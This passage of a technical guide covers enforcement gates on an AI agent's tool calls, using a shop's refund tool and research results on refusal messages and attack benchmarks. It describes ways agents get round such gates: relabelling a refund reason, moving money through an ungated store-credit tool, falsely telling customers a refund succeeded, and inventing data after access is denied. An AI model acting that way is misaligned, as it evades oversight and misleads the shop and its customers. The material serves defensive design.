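        return refuse("order flagged for fraud")
    if total > order.paid:
        return refuse("refunds would exceed the price paid")

    needs_approval = total > 200 or not supported(reason, order)
    if needs_approval and not state.approvals.cover(order_id, total, reason):
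        return refuse("no supervisor approval for this total")

    return allow(order_id, amount, reason)
```

For order 8841, the refund of 200 passes. The refund of 150 would bring the total to 350, so the gate refuses it unless a supervisor has approved that total. Checking the total also catches accidental repeats. If a supervisor approves 250 and the agent issues the refund twice, the second call would bring the total to 500, which the approval doesn't cover.

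Somebody still has to decide which refunds to add together. If the check adds them up per order, a customer with two orders can receive 200 on each. A sum per customer per month would catch that, but it would also send a larger number of honest customers to a supervisor. The written policy of "every refund above 200" may not define what counts as one refund.

toolwall offers caps on the number of calls, on calls to each tool and on spending in dollars. A cap on calls is a weak substitute for a sum. With a cap of 20 calls and a limit of 200 per refund, the agent could still pay out 4,000.

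### Changes between the check and the payment

Summing works only if the total is up to date. Suppose the model requests the refunds of 200 and 150 in the same response, and the harness runs both calls at once. Each check reads a total of zero for earlier refunds on the order and adds only its own amount. Both calls pass, and the customer receives 350.

Sankar and colleagues prevent this with a reservation. Their runtime records an allowed call before it invokes the tool, and later decisions count it even though it hasn't finished. An operation that the policy allows only once becomes unavailable as soon as the runtime records it. In the shop's wrapper, the check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step:

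```
function wrapped_issue_refund(call):
    atomically:
        verdict = try decide(call.tool, call.arguments, read_state())
                  on error: refuse("the check could not run")
        log(call, verdict)
        if verdict.allowed:
            reserve(verdict.args)

    if not verdict.allowed:
        return result(call.id, is_error = true, text = verdict.text)

    receipt = issue_refund(verdict.args)
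    settle_reservation(verdict.args, receipt)
    return result(call.id, is_error = false, text = receipt)
```

`state.refunded` now has to count reservations as well as completed refunds. If the call for 200 reaches the atomic step first, it reserves 200, and the check on the call for 150 then computes a total of 350. If the payment service never responds, the reservation stays in place until the shop knows the outcome.

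The atomic step only prevents conflicts between calls that go through the wrapper. A colleague who issues a refund from the back office in the same second can still make the total wrong. toolwall's documentation warns that an approved `delete_records(id=42)` deletes whichever record has ID 42 when the tool runs, even if somebody has replaced it since the check. It recommends checking again inside the tool's own database transaction, for example with a compare-and-swap on a version number. The gate reads the order at version 7, and the tool writes the refund only if the order is still at version 7. If the colleague's refund has moved it to version 8, the write fails and the wrapper can repeat the check.

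Sankar and colleagues use a similar marker in their runtime. Each snapshot of the state carries a digest of the data the authorisation depends on. A customer's confirmation is valid only for the exact action, arguments and state for which the customer gave it.

The gap can last much longer if a person has to approve the call. A run that pauses for approval on Friday may resume on Monday, and the customer may have received a refund by phone in the meantime. The gate should check the call again when the run resumes.

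### Other tools with the same effect

The shop's agent may also have an `issue_store_credit` tool. If only `issue_refund` has a gate, the agent can refund 200 and give the remaining 150 as credit. The shop could treat both as money returned to the customer, keep one total, and have both wrappers call the same function. A gift card or a price change on a paid order would count toward that total too.

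The official examples show how easily a developer can miss a second route. Anthropic's hook for `.env` files runs only when the agent calls the `Write` or `Edit` tool, so an agent with a shell could still write the file with a command. OpenAI's tool guardrails have exceptions besides the hosted and built-in tools. According to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide, they don't apply to a handoff, in which one agent transfers the conversation to another, and a developer can't attach them directly to an agent used as a tool. If the shop's agent hands a complaint to a specialist agent, the specialist's refund tool needs its own gate.

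Sankar and colleagues' gate stops any call whose effect it can't model. In tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, such calls made up 13% of the 24,461 that the gate stopped during attacks, and they included general shell commands. This closes the route, but it also makes the shell useless to the agent. A shop could instead put the check inside the one service that holds the payment credentials. Every tool would then have to pass through it, including any added later.

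### When the gate cannot reach a verdict

A gate can crash, time out or fail to find a fact. Reddy and colleagues made their airline gates fail open. If a gate raises an exception, the harness records the error and lets the original call run, so a bug in a gate doesn't create new false refusals. Sankar and colleagues made their gates fail closed, so a call is allowed only if every relevant rule evaluated without an error. Their evaluator distinguishes an error from a rule that evaluates to false.

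That distinction matters most for prohibitions, which in Yu and colleagues' compiler let a call pass when a fact is missing. The shop's line `if order.fraud_flag` is safe only because the lookup raises an error when nobody has run the fraud check. In a language that returns an empty value for a missing field, the same line would let the refund through. A missing fact can also go unnoticed in an "or" condition when the other half is true. Requiring an error-free evaluation covers both cases.

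The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on which calls the gate breaks on. Let q be the share of wrong calls among them, with L and K again the costs of a wrong call and a false refusal. Letting them all through costs qL per call, and refusing them all costs (1 − q)K. Refusing is cheaper if

q > K / (K + L)

With the invented figures used earlier, a wrong refund costs 250 and a false refusal 15, so the threshold is about 5.7%. Only 2% of the shop's refund calls are wrong. If the gate's database goes down and the outage affects all calls alike, letting them through costs an average of 5 per call and refusing them costs 14.70, so failing open is cheaper.

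Many errors have causes that a customer may be able to influence, though, such as a malformed argument. In Python, if an amount arrives as the text "250", checking whether it exceeds 200 raises an exception. If the gate fails open, that exception cancels the limit, and anyone who discovers this can switch the gate off. The share of affected calls that must be wrong before refusing is cheaper also falls as the possible loss grows. With a loss of 10,000 per wrong call, that share is 0.15%.

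Failing open is therefore defensible for lookups, and for a new rule on an action that staff can reverse, provided somebody reads the error log. Actions in a simulated airline count as reversible because no real passenger loses a seat. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should fail closed. Jin and colleagues likewise list fail-closed execution among the responses to irreversible side effects.

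Even without an outage, failing closed blocks calls whenever part of the check fails. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, 72 of the 1,702 calls that didn't run (about 4%) had failed because of faults in the adapter, the code that supplies the policy with facts. A hung check can also keep the customer waiting. In Anthropic's toolkit, if the hook before a call times out, the call doesn't run and the model is told why, but the default timeout is ten minutes. A shop with customers waiting in a chat should set a much shorter one.

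### Hooks in current frameworks

Current toolkits provide a place for this code, but some of them don't pass the refusal on to the model.

A guardrail in OpenAI's toolkit can refuse a call with either a message or an exception. OpenAI's library of ready-made guardrails uses the message by default, so the agent can continue and explain the problem to the user. LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* gives the developer's function the call, the current state and a handler that runs the tool. The function can refuse the call by returning a message without using the handler. In AWS's Strands toolkit, a function that runs before each call can cancel it by setting `cancel_tool` to a message.

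LiteLLM works at a different point, as a proxy between an application and the companies that serve the models. The rules in its *Tool Permission Guardrail* match patterns in tool names, so they can block `issue_refund` but can't limit a refund to 200. When a rule blocks a call, the application receives an error and the model receives no tool result. A "rewrite" setting returns ordinary text in place of the call.

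| Toolkit | How a gate refuses | Whether the model sees the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `rejectContent` with a message, or `throwException` | Yes with the message; no with the exception, which halts the run |
| Anthropic Claude Agent SDK | `deny` from a `PreToolUse` hook, with a reason | Yes, in the tool result |
| LangChain tool-call middleware | Returns a message without running the handler | Yes; an exception propagates unless the developer has configured error handling |
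| AWS Strands | Sets `cancel_tool` to a message | Probably; AWS's post doesn't spell out where the message goes |
| LiteLLM proxy | Blocks or rewrites the model's response | No |
| Model Context Protocol | The tool's server returns an error | Yes for a tool error; no for a protocol error |

With the Model Context Protocol, the check can run on the server that provides the tool, so it covers every agent that connects, whichever toolkit the agent's developer used.

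A gate's position among other hooks can also matter, depending on the toolkit. In Anthropic's toolkit, all matching hooks run, and a single denial blocks the call whatever the others return. In TanStack's toolkit for AI applications, the first hook that returns a decision ends the evaluation. The gate should come first there, because an earlier hook that returned a decision would prevent it from running.

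In LangChain, a payment gate should usually be the last hook defined. There, it sits next to the tool and checks every attempt. The first hook defined becomes the outermost layer, and a layer can run the layers inside it several times to retry a failed call. If the gate is outside a layer that retries, it checks the refund once, but the tool may pay it twice. A developer who moves a gate between TanStack and LangChain without changing its position could therefore weaken it.

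In Anthropic's toolkit, a hook can return an asynchronous result, which lets the agent continue without waiting. This suits logging, but a check written this way can't block anything.

Each of these hooks takes ordinary program code, which ties the rule to one toolkit. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026) designed *AgentSpec*, a research language for writing such rules separately. As Sankar and colleagues describe it, each rule has a trigger, predicates and an enforcement action. For the shop, the trigger would be a call that returns money to a customer. The predicates would check the total and whether approval is missing, and the enforcement action would stop the call. This layout makes the trigger easy to see, so a reviewer could notice that it omits store credit.

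Using a policy language still requires translating the policy into formal rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean to cover 43 tools in the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom domains. They drafted the rules with a model's help, then reviewed and corrected them by hand.

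## Writing the message that goes back to the model

When the gate refuses a call, the wrapper returns a message instead of a receipt, and the model's next step depends partly on what that message contains. The shop's gate returns a short reason, such as "no supervisor approval for this total". A developer could include less detail or much more.

### Six ways to respond

Take the request for 250 on order 8841 again, with no approval on record. Suppose the shop has also given its agent a `request_approval` tool, which puts a request in a supervisor's queue but cannot write to the approval record.

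| Response | What the wrapper returns | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "Refund not issued." | The call didn't run. The cause could be an outage, a bad argument or a rule. |
| Failed rule | "Refund not issued: no supervisor approval on record for this total." | Approval is missing, but not how to get it. |
| Hint | The same, plus "Use `request_approval` to ask for it." | What is missing and what to do next. |
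| Complete call | "This call would pass: `issue_refund(8841, 200, "late delivery")`." | Which values pass, and that the limit is probably 200. |
| Silent rewrite | A receipt for 200 | The refund went through. |
| End of the run | Nothing | Nothing, because the harness doesn't call the model again. |

The hint and the complete call both contain *guidance*, the part of a refusal message that gives the next step or describes what would pass.

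A bare denial gives no reason for the failure, so trying the call again is a reasonable response. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested the effect of different error messages on five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. They replayed tasks from a tool-use benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same saved state with different error texts. When the cause was a rate limit, the models completed 59% of the tasks after the message "Operation failed." and only 5% after a message that gave the cause. Repeating the call was the right response in that test, but after a refusal it is usually wasted, and a bare denial does nothing to discourage it.

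A silent rewrite can mislead the customer as well as the model. The model requested 250 and received a success result, so it may well send the customer a message confirming that 250 is on its way. Rewriting is harmless when it doesn't change the meaning, such as when the gate trims spaces from a label. If a gate changes an amount or a recipient, it should report the change in the result.

Ending the run has side effects that depend on the framework. *Exceptions & Retries*, a documentation page for the open-source agent framework Agno, describes two exceptions a tool can raise. `RetryAgentRun` passes a message to the model as a tool error, and `StopAgentRun` ends the loop. After `StopAgentRun`, other calls the model issued in the same batch can still run, and the framework records the run as completed, so a shop that used it for refusals would need its own record of which customers had left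 without an answer.

### LeanGuard's comparison of two messages

In their LeanGuard experiments, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with a fuller message on 278 τ²-bench tasks (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom), using five open-weight Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task once without a gate, once with a gate that reported only that the call had not run, and once with a gate that also gave feedback. The feedback included the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

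The table gives their results. A *recovery* is a refused action that later runs because the agent has met the missing requirement.

| Model | Task success: no gate | Bare denial | Feedback | Refused calls: bare denial | Feedback | Recoveries: bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 426 | 383 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 271 | 144 | 8 | 13 |
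| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 91 | 62 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 88 | 57 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 107 | 73 | 3 | 10 |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 983 | 719 | 34 | 48 |

Feedback reduced the number of refused calls from 983 to 719. After a refusal, agents repeated the identical call and were refused again 22% of the time, down from 30%. Recoveries rose from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions (p = 0.02).

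The effect on task success is less certain. Compared with no gate, the bare denial lowered success by 3.8 percentage points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.007). The gate with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which isn't (p = 0.21). Success was 2.0 points higher with feedback than with the bare denial, but that difference isn't significant either (p = 0.13), so it remains unclear whether feedback restores the lost success.

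Recoveries can explain only part of that two-point gain, which corresponds to 28 more solved episodes out of 1,390. Agents solved 25 episodes containing a recovery with bare denials and 35 with feedback, so the extra recoveries account for about ten of the 28. The rest could come from agents wasting fewer turns, or from chance.

The 27B model is the exception. Its recoveries rose the most, from 3 to 10, but its task success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. It solved 43 tasks only with the bare denial and 30 only with feedback. In 35 of those 43, the agent with feedback never had a call refused, so feedback could not have caused the failure. Sankar and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the simulated customers' behavior between runs. Excluding tasks in which neither gate refused anything, the bare denial leads by only 13 to 9, which is well within chance (p = 0.52).

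The overall loss came from retail tasks, where success with feedback was 7.9 points lower than without a gate. Success rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and telecom domains. One retail rule, which allows a single modification per order, is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 refusals. Some of the loss may therefore come from the rules, regardless of what the message says.

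Even with feedback, the agents recovered fewer than one in ten refused actions. Many of those actions should never have run, so the low rate is not as bad as it sounds. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals from both gates by the fix each one needed. The right-hand column adds what a useful message would contain.

| Fix needed | Refusals | Useful content of the message |
|---|---|---|
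| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 | Which tool to use |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 | The missing step |
| Different argument values | 252 | The requirement that the value has to meet |
| None: the action had already happened | 191 | That the job is done |
| The customer's approval | 185 | What to ask the customer |
| None: the policy forbids the action | 153 | That no retry can succeed |

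In 344 cases, about one in five, the agent should have stopped trying, so a hint that always proposes a next call would be wrong in all of them.

The study has limits that matter for anyone copying its messages. It tested models from only one family, used a model to simulate the customers, and used another model call in place of the screen where customers confirm an action. The feedback also combined the rule, the evidence and the hint, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped.

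### Refusals that no message could remedy

On DTap, the benchmark of attacks, the gate's feedback had little chance to help with ordinary tasks because Sankar and colleagues ran a read-only deployment. The agent could read the customer's records and public data, but it had no permission to change anything and no way to obtain that permission. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks through the user's own instructions, from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks planted in data, and from 53.1% to 12.5% for ordinary tasks.

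Telecom was the only domain where ordinary work didn't suffer, because its ordinary tasks rarely involve changes. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and legal work, success on ordinary tasks dropped to zero. Across all domains, agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without the gate that they failed with it. In 992 of these, the gate had refused to register a medical patient. In another 810, the first call it refused was a write for which the deployment had issued no authority or approval.

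An agent cannot obtain an approval that nobody issues, however clear the hint. The attack figures need the same caution, because a deployment that permits ordinary writes would probably stop fewer attacks. Some attacks also work without a forbidden call. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the gate, the gate allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill.

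### Supplying the corrected call

LeanGuard's repair search could give the model a complete replacement call instead of a hint. The search tries up to 32 edits of the refused call, in order of preference, and returns the first one that it can prove the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return a call that spends 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

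The search repaired 88 of the 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values, with a median time of two milliseconds per refusal. In 64 of the 88, the repair sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search did much worse where the records pointed less clearly to one answer, repairing 4 of 58 refused requests to pay a telecom bill and none of 38 refused airline bookings. The 27B model had six refusals of this kind, and the search repaired none of them.

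Agents that later made the repaired call on their own solved the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't show that supplying the repair during the run would have helped the others, because the agents that found the fix alone were probably doing better anyway.

For the shop, the original payment method is a good candidate for repair. The amount isn't, since nobody agreed to 200.

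### Feedback in two other systems

Larger effects come from data flow control, a database technique that checks where a value came from as well as what it is. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues applied it to agents in *Environment Steering* (2026). Their harness stores prompts, tool calls and results as table rows, and a policy states which earlier rows a new call may draw on. In one shopping task, the user wants to buy a T-shirt again, and the agent may add a product to the cart only if the product number comes from the T-shirt's row in the order history. A product number from an advertisement in the user's email fails that check.

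After a violation, the harness returns the failed constraint, a message written for that policy and the tables the arguments should come from. The model then writes a database query that fetches the arguments from those tables, and the harness checks the new call the same way. Summers and colleagues call this a constraint-aware retry. They used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to compare it with two simpler responses to violations on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks under attack.

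| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Generic message: "You have violated a security policy." | −10.5 points |
| Constraint-aware retry | +6.5 points |

Attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three, so the message affected only whether the agent finished its work. The 17-point difference between a generic and a specific message is much larger than any difference in the LeanGuard results.

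The shop shouldn't expect as much, because a model wrote these policies separately for each task. The message for the shopping task, "Buy shirt from order history", in effect repeats the user's request to an agent that an attacker has just diverted. Somebody writes a fixed gate before the customer arrives, so its message can't restate the customer's request. Specific messages also can't make up for a bad rule. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it because some policies were too strict.

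Results with feedback from a guard model also support this. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate each proposed call and explain the rating, and returned its output to the agent. It compared this with LlamaFirewall, which aborts the run, using the same guard model in both. On AgentDojo, an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model, completed 42.8% of its tasks under attack with feedback, 20.8% with LlamaFirewall and 26.9% without any guard. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with either defence and 56.2% of the time without one. LlamaFirewall also used a separate filter on the input, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of feedback.

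In another test, Mou and colleagues gave a smaller agent only the guard's rating, without its explanation. Attack success rose from 7.0% to 26.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 58.1% to 52.5%. The message affected safety as well as task completion here, whereas in the data flow experiment attacks failed regardless of the message. This is probably because ToolSafe relies more on the agent to act on the feedback, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent sometimes fails to do so.

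Sankar and colleagues also ran ToolSafe on τ²-bench, where the problem is policy mistakes instead of attacks. The share of episodes in which a forbidden call took effect fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, which isn't a significant change.

### When guidance helps

Guidance helps most when the agent can meet the requirement but can't work out from its own call what is missing. Xu and Wu covered seven kinds of failure. When the fault was in the call itself, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, no error text changed the completion rate by more than four points compared with "Operation failed." The models could identify these mistakes from the call. The wording mattered much more when a permission was missing, which is the case closest to a gate's refusal. Agents completed none of the tasks when the message gave only the cause, 28% when it said "Please re-authorize to continue." and 53% when it named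 the login tool.

The message must also name a step that the agent can take. For an expired login, the models recovered 82% of the time when the message gave only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents couldn't do, reduced recovery to 45%. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 75% to 6%, and in most of its failures it left the repair to the user even though it had a working login tool. A shop that writes "have a supervisor approve this in the back office" risks the same result, because the agent has no access to the back office. The message should name `request_approval` instead.

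Very small models may not correct a call even when the refusal explains what is wrong with it. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), a refusal listed the missing fields, but one model sent the same malformed call four times and another sent four new malformed calls. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a probable cause of such repetition in six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed call in the conversation raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54 in a choice among four actions. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect.

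Telling the model not to repeat the call did not remove that effect. Replacing the recorded call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of it. Deleting the attempt made repetition worse, because the model then faced the same situation that produced the mistake. Commercial agents usually run on much larger models, so these numbers may not apply to them. Still, there is no downside to a refusal message that describes the problem without quoting the call.

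### When guidance gives away the answer

The case for guidance is weaker when the rule depends on a value the model declares. The shop's first gate required approval for any refund with the reason "goodwill". Suppose its message had been "Goodwill refunds need approval. Refunds up to 200 for late or damaged parcels do not." That message would be accurate and specific, but it would also give the model two labels that would get the payment through.

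In an invented example, the model mislabels 10 of 200 small goodwill refunds at the first attempt, so those pass and the gate refuses the other 190. If the refusal message leads the model to relabel half of the 190, another 95 pass. In total, 105 refunds go out without approval, and the gate stops fewer than half of the 200 instead of 95%. The log would show frequent refusals and an agent that usually recovers from them, as it would if the gate were working.

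One of Agno's code examples has this problem in a harmless form. A user asks the agent to add milk to a shopping list. The tool requires at least three items, so it returns an error with an instruction to add two more. The user never mentioned any others, so the easiest way for the model to meet the minimum is to invent them. The tool also puts the milk on the list before it raises the error, so a model that retries as if nothing had happened might add milk twice.

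Including a complete call in the message carries the most risk, since the model only has to copy it. MENTOR, the business travel system, also gives its agents suggested calls.

Withholding the passing value is only a partial defence. The policy in the prompt may already contain it, the tool's schema may list every permitted reason, and an agent that keeps retrying can find it by trial and error. A vague message also makes it harder for an agent to correct an honest mistake. The shop's later gate avoids most of this problem by looking for evidence behind each label.

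When no record can confirm a value, the author of a message can ask whether the shop would be content if the model always sent the value that the message gives. The message should include the original payment method or the correct date format because the shop would be content with that, but it would not be content if the model always sent the same reason code or the same value for a field like `user_confirmed`.

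### Drafting the message

The message for order 8841 should therefore include the requirement for a supervisor's approval but leave out the limit of 200 and the labels that pass. If it included the limit, the model could offer the customer 200 to avoid the wait. The same text then works for both a large refund and a small one without supporting evidence, and it doesn't reveal which condition failed.

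The message should also make clear whether any retry can succeed. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sorted tool errors into temporary, fixable and permanent ones and attached a fixed sentence to each kind. For permanent errors, they used the sentence to tell the model that neither a retry nor new arguments would help and that it should tell the user what had happened. They tested this on a coding agent that was denied access to a data service. With the sentence, the agent made a single request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and otherwise wrote a results file with invented data. Twelve runs is a small sample, and the sentence also arrived in a new user message, so its position may have contributed to the result.

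The message's position mattered for some models. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call in the history with the note, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 2% of permanent errors. It stopped after 95% when they left the history untouched, and after 100% when they kept the failed call and added the note in a new user message. Stronger wording didn't fix the same problem in a smaller Llama model, so a developer whose agent ignores refusals could try moving the message before rewording it.

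Classifying errors by their text is unreliable. On one benchmark, Woo and colleagues' rules attached the right sentence to only 29.8% of explicit errors, and a client with access to the exact fault type did 17 to 19 points better. A gate has the same advantage as that client because it can identify which rule failed.

Finally, the message should give the agent an acceptable way to stop. If the only next step is another call, the agent may keep calling until its retry budget runs out. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared ways of wording a search tool's refusal when the agent should not answer. The two agents that respected refusals withheld an answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never did. It searched more and then answered, and in 72% of the episodes where it wrongly answered,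 its reasoning included a finding it had never seen. When an agent ignores refusals like this, only the hard-coded gate can protect the money.

The shop's messages could look like this:

| Reason for the refusal | Can a retry succeed? | Message |
|---|---|---|
| No approval for this total | Yes, after approval | "Refund not issued. It needs a supervisor's approval, and none is on record. Use `request_approval` to ask for it. Until then, the refund will not go through. If the customer does not want to wait, explain that the request is with a supervisor and end the conversation." |
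| Order belongs to someone else | Not on this order | "Refund not issued. This customer cannot receive a refund on this order. Ask them to check the order number. If it is correct, pass the case to a colleague." |
| Fraud flag | No | "Refund not issued. Only staff can handle refunds on this order, so no further attempt will succeed. Tell the customer that a colleague will get in touch." |
| The check could not run | Perhaps | "Refund not issued because of a technical fault. No money has moved. Try once more, then pass the case to a colleague." |

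The message about fraud leaves out the word "fraud" because the agent may repeat to the customer whatever it reads. The message also has the agent make a promise, so the wrapper should open a ticket for the colleague at the same time.

The last message can safely invite a retry only because the gate failed before the tool ran. If the payment service itself times out, the refund may already have gone through, and Woo and colleagues warn that a repeated call could then pay it twice. In that case the wrapper should check whether the refund went through before it sends the model any message about retrying.

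## What agents do after a refusal

A refusal stops the payment but leaves the customer's request open. The model receives the refusal message and can then make another tool call or reply to the customer.

### What each course looks like in a log

Most rows of this table start after the agent has called `issue_refund(8841, 250, "late delivery")` and the gate has refused because there is no approval. The fourth row starts from a refused goodwill refund of 150 on order 8850. That customer is angry about a rude phone call, but the parcel also arrived a day late.

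| Course | What the agent does next | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Calls `request_approval(8841, 250)`; a supervisor approves; the same refund runs | The same call, first refused and later allowed, with a new approval in between |
| Identical retry | Calls `issue_refund(8841, 250, "late delivery")`; refused | Two refusals with the same arguments and no change in the records |
| Changed call, also refused | Calls `issue_refund(8841, 240, "late delivery")`; refused | Two refusals on the same order with different arguments |
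| Changed call that passes but breaks the policy | Calls `issue_refund(8850, 150, "late delivery")`; runs | A refusal, a new reason and a payment |
| Switch to another tool | Calls `issue_store_credit(8841, 250)`; runs if that tool has no gate | A refusal in the refund log, and a credit only in a log that covers both tools |
| Giving up | Makes no call; tells the customer that the refund has not gone through | The refusal is the last tool entry |
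| False report of success | Makes no call; tells the customer that 250 is on its way | The refusal is the last tool entry |

An analyst can identify a recovery only if the log includes the state that the gate read, because the refused call and the allowed one are identical. Recoveries are associated with success. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of the recovered actions belonged to episodes that the agent solved. The agent solved only about 35% of the episodes that contained a refusal and no recovery, although some of those tasks may have been harder.

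Counting repeated calls is a poor way to find retries. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, reports how often failed runs call the same tool consecutively with different arguments, but notes that these calls may be fetching the next page of results or separate items. Similarly, two consecutive refund calls may be for different orders. A log should therefore link each retry to the preceding refusal by order number and tool.

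The policy breach on order 8850 is the hardest to find because it looks like a successful correction. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, scores recovery as the share of calls after an error that change the arguments or switch tools, instead of the agent repeating the call or giving up. By that measure, relabelling a goodwill refund counts as a recovery. The shop could list every payment where the agent was first refused on the same order and then changed the reason, but somebody would still have to read those conversations.

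A benchmark's success score can miss such calls as well. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, an agent has to look up a patient's insurance status and include it when registering the patient. When an unguarded Qwen3 agent did these tasks, 68% of the runs scored as successful contained a registration that didn't match the lookups.

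Switching tools is often the right response, for instance when the agent passes the case to a colleague. But it is a problem if the other tool moves the same money without the same check.

An agent that gives up leaves the same tool log as one that falsely reports success, so the shop has to compare the agent's last message with the shop's payment records. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, sorts what agents do after an error into 14 categories, one of which covers both giving up and getting stuck in a loop. The shop should count giving up and looping separately, because an agent that stops after one refusal and explains the delay is doing well.

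More capable models don't reliably stop after a refusal either. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, a search tool refused when its passages could not answer the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 then withheld an answer only 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% when the tool returned the irrelevant passages. An instruction in the prompt worked better, raising the rate for these two models to 17.3%. The shop shouldn't expect the same rates, because a missing answer differs from a forbidden payment. But it can't assume a strong model will report a refusal to the customer.

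### A simple model of what follows

A small probability model shows how these courses add up. All of its numbers are invented.

| Next step after a refusal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical retry, refused again | 0.30 |
| Changed call, also refused | 0.20 |
| Proper fix, which runs | 0.30 |
| Wrong call that passes | 0.05 |
| Stop | 0.15 |

The "stop" category includes both honest and false final reports. A switch to another tool counts as a fix, a wrong call or another refusal, depending on its result.

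Suppose these probabilities stay the same after every refusal. The next step then leads to another refusal with probability r = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The first refusal has already happened, a second follows with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The average number of refused calls is therefore

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r) = 2

The final shares follow from the same sum. The agent makes a proper fix immediately with probability 0.30, after one more refusal with probability 0.30r, and after two more with probability 0.30r². Adding these up gives

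- fixed: 0.30 / (1 − 0.50) = 60%
- wrongly passed: 0.05 / (1 − 0.50) = 10%
- stopped: 0.15 / (1 − 0.50) = 30%

In the first step after 1,000 refused refunds, the agent fixes the problem in 300 cases, makes a wrong payment in 50, stops in 150 and is refused again in 500. Those 500 cases then divide in the same proportions.

Wrong calls make up 5% of the next steps after a refusal but 10% of the final outcomes. Each repeat gives the agent another chance to find a call that passes.

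In the model, a fall in refused calls is also weak evidence of improvement. If a better message eliminates identical retries and the other four probabilities rise in proportion, the average drops from 2 refused calls to 1.4. The final shares stay at 60%, 10% and 30%, so there are fewer refused calls, but the share of customers who get a proper refund doesn't change. If the message instead turns a sixth of the identical retries into wrong calls that pass, the probability of such a wrong call rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The average still falls, to 1.8, but wrong payments rise from 10% to 18% of outcomes.

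*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed version of this model to records of real agent runs. It treats a run as a chain of states that ends in either success or failure. The shop's model needs a separate ending for wrong payments because they would look like successes in a log.

### When the steps are not independent

Under the model's assumptions, a tenth refusal has the same effect on the agent as the first, even though the conversation is by then longer and contains nine more failed calls.

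In Gumaan's experiments with small models, recording a failed call made the model more likely to repeat it. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. In the shop example, suppose that after an identical retry the probability of another one rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and the other four probabilities halve, while after a changed call the original probabilities apply again. The average number of refused calls then rises from 2 to 2.6. The final shares of fixes, wrong payments and stops don't change, because the ratio between them is the same after every refusal.

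*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the same problem across whole attempts at a task, using a higher error rate when the failed attempt stays in the context. According to Gumaan, a fit to results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, shows that treating attempts as independent overestimates the success rate within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. The paper recommends clearing the context before a retry, but Gumaan found that clearing it multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 without changing task success. Clearing the context after a refusal would also delete the reason for the refusal, so the agent would probably request the same refund again.

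Differences between refusals can distort the model much more than memory does. Suppose half of the refused refunds need only an approval, and the other half are on orders with a fraud flag and will be refused on every retry.

| Next step | Approval needed | Fraud flag | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused again | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Proper fix | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong call that passes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
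| Stop | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The averages logged after the first refusal would be the same as before. But refunds with a fraud flag now average 10 refused calls and the others 1.1, so the overall average is 5.6 instead of 2. Only 33% of refunds end in a proper fix, while 6% end in a wrong payment and 61% stop. A shop that measured the first step correctly and then applied the simple model would predict nearly twice as many fixes as it got.

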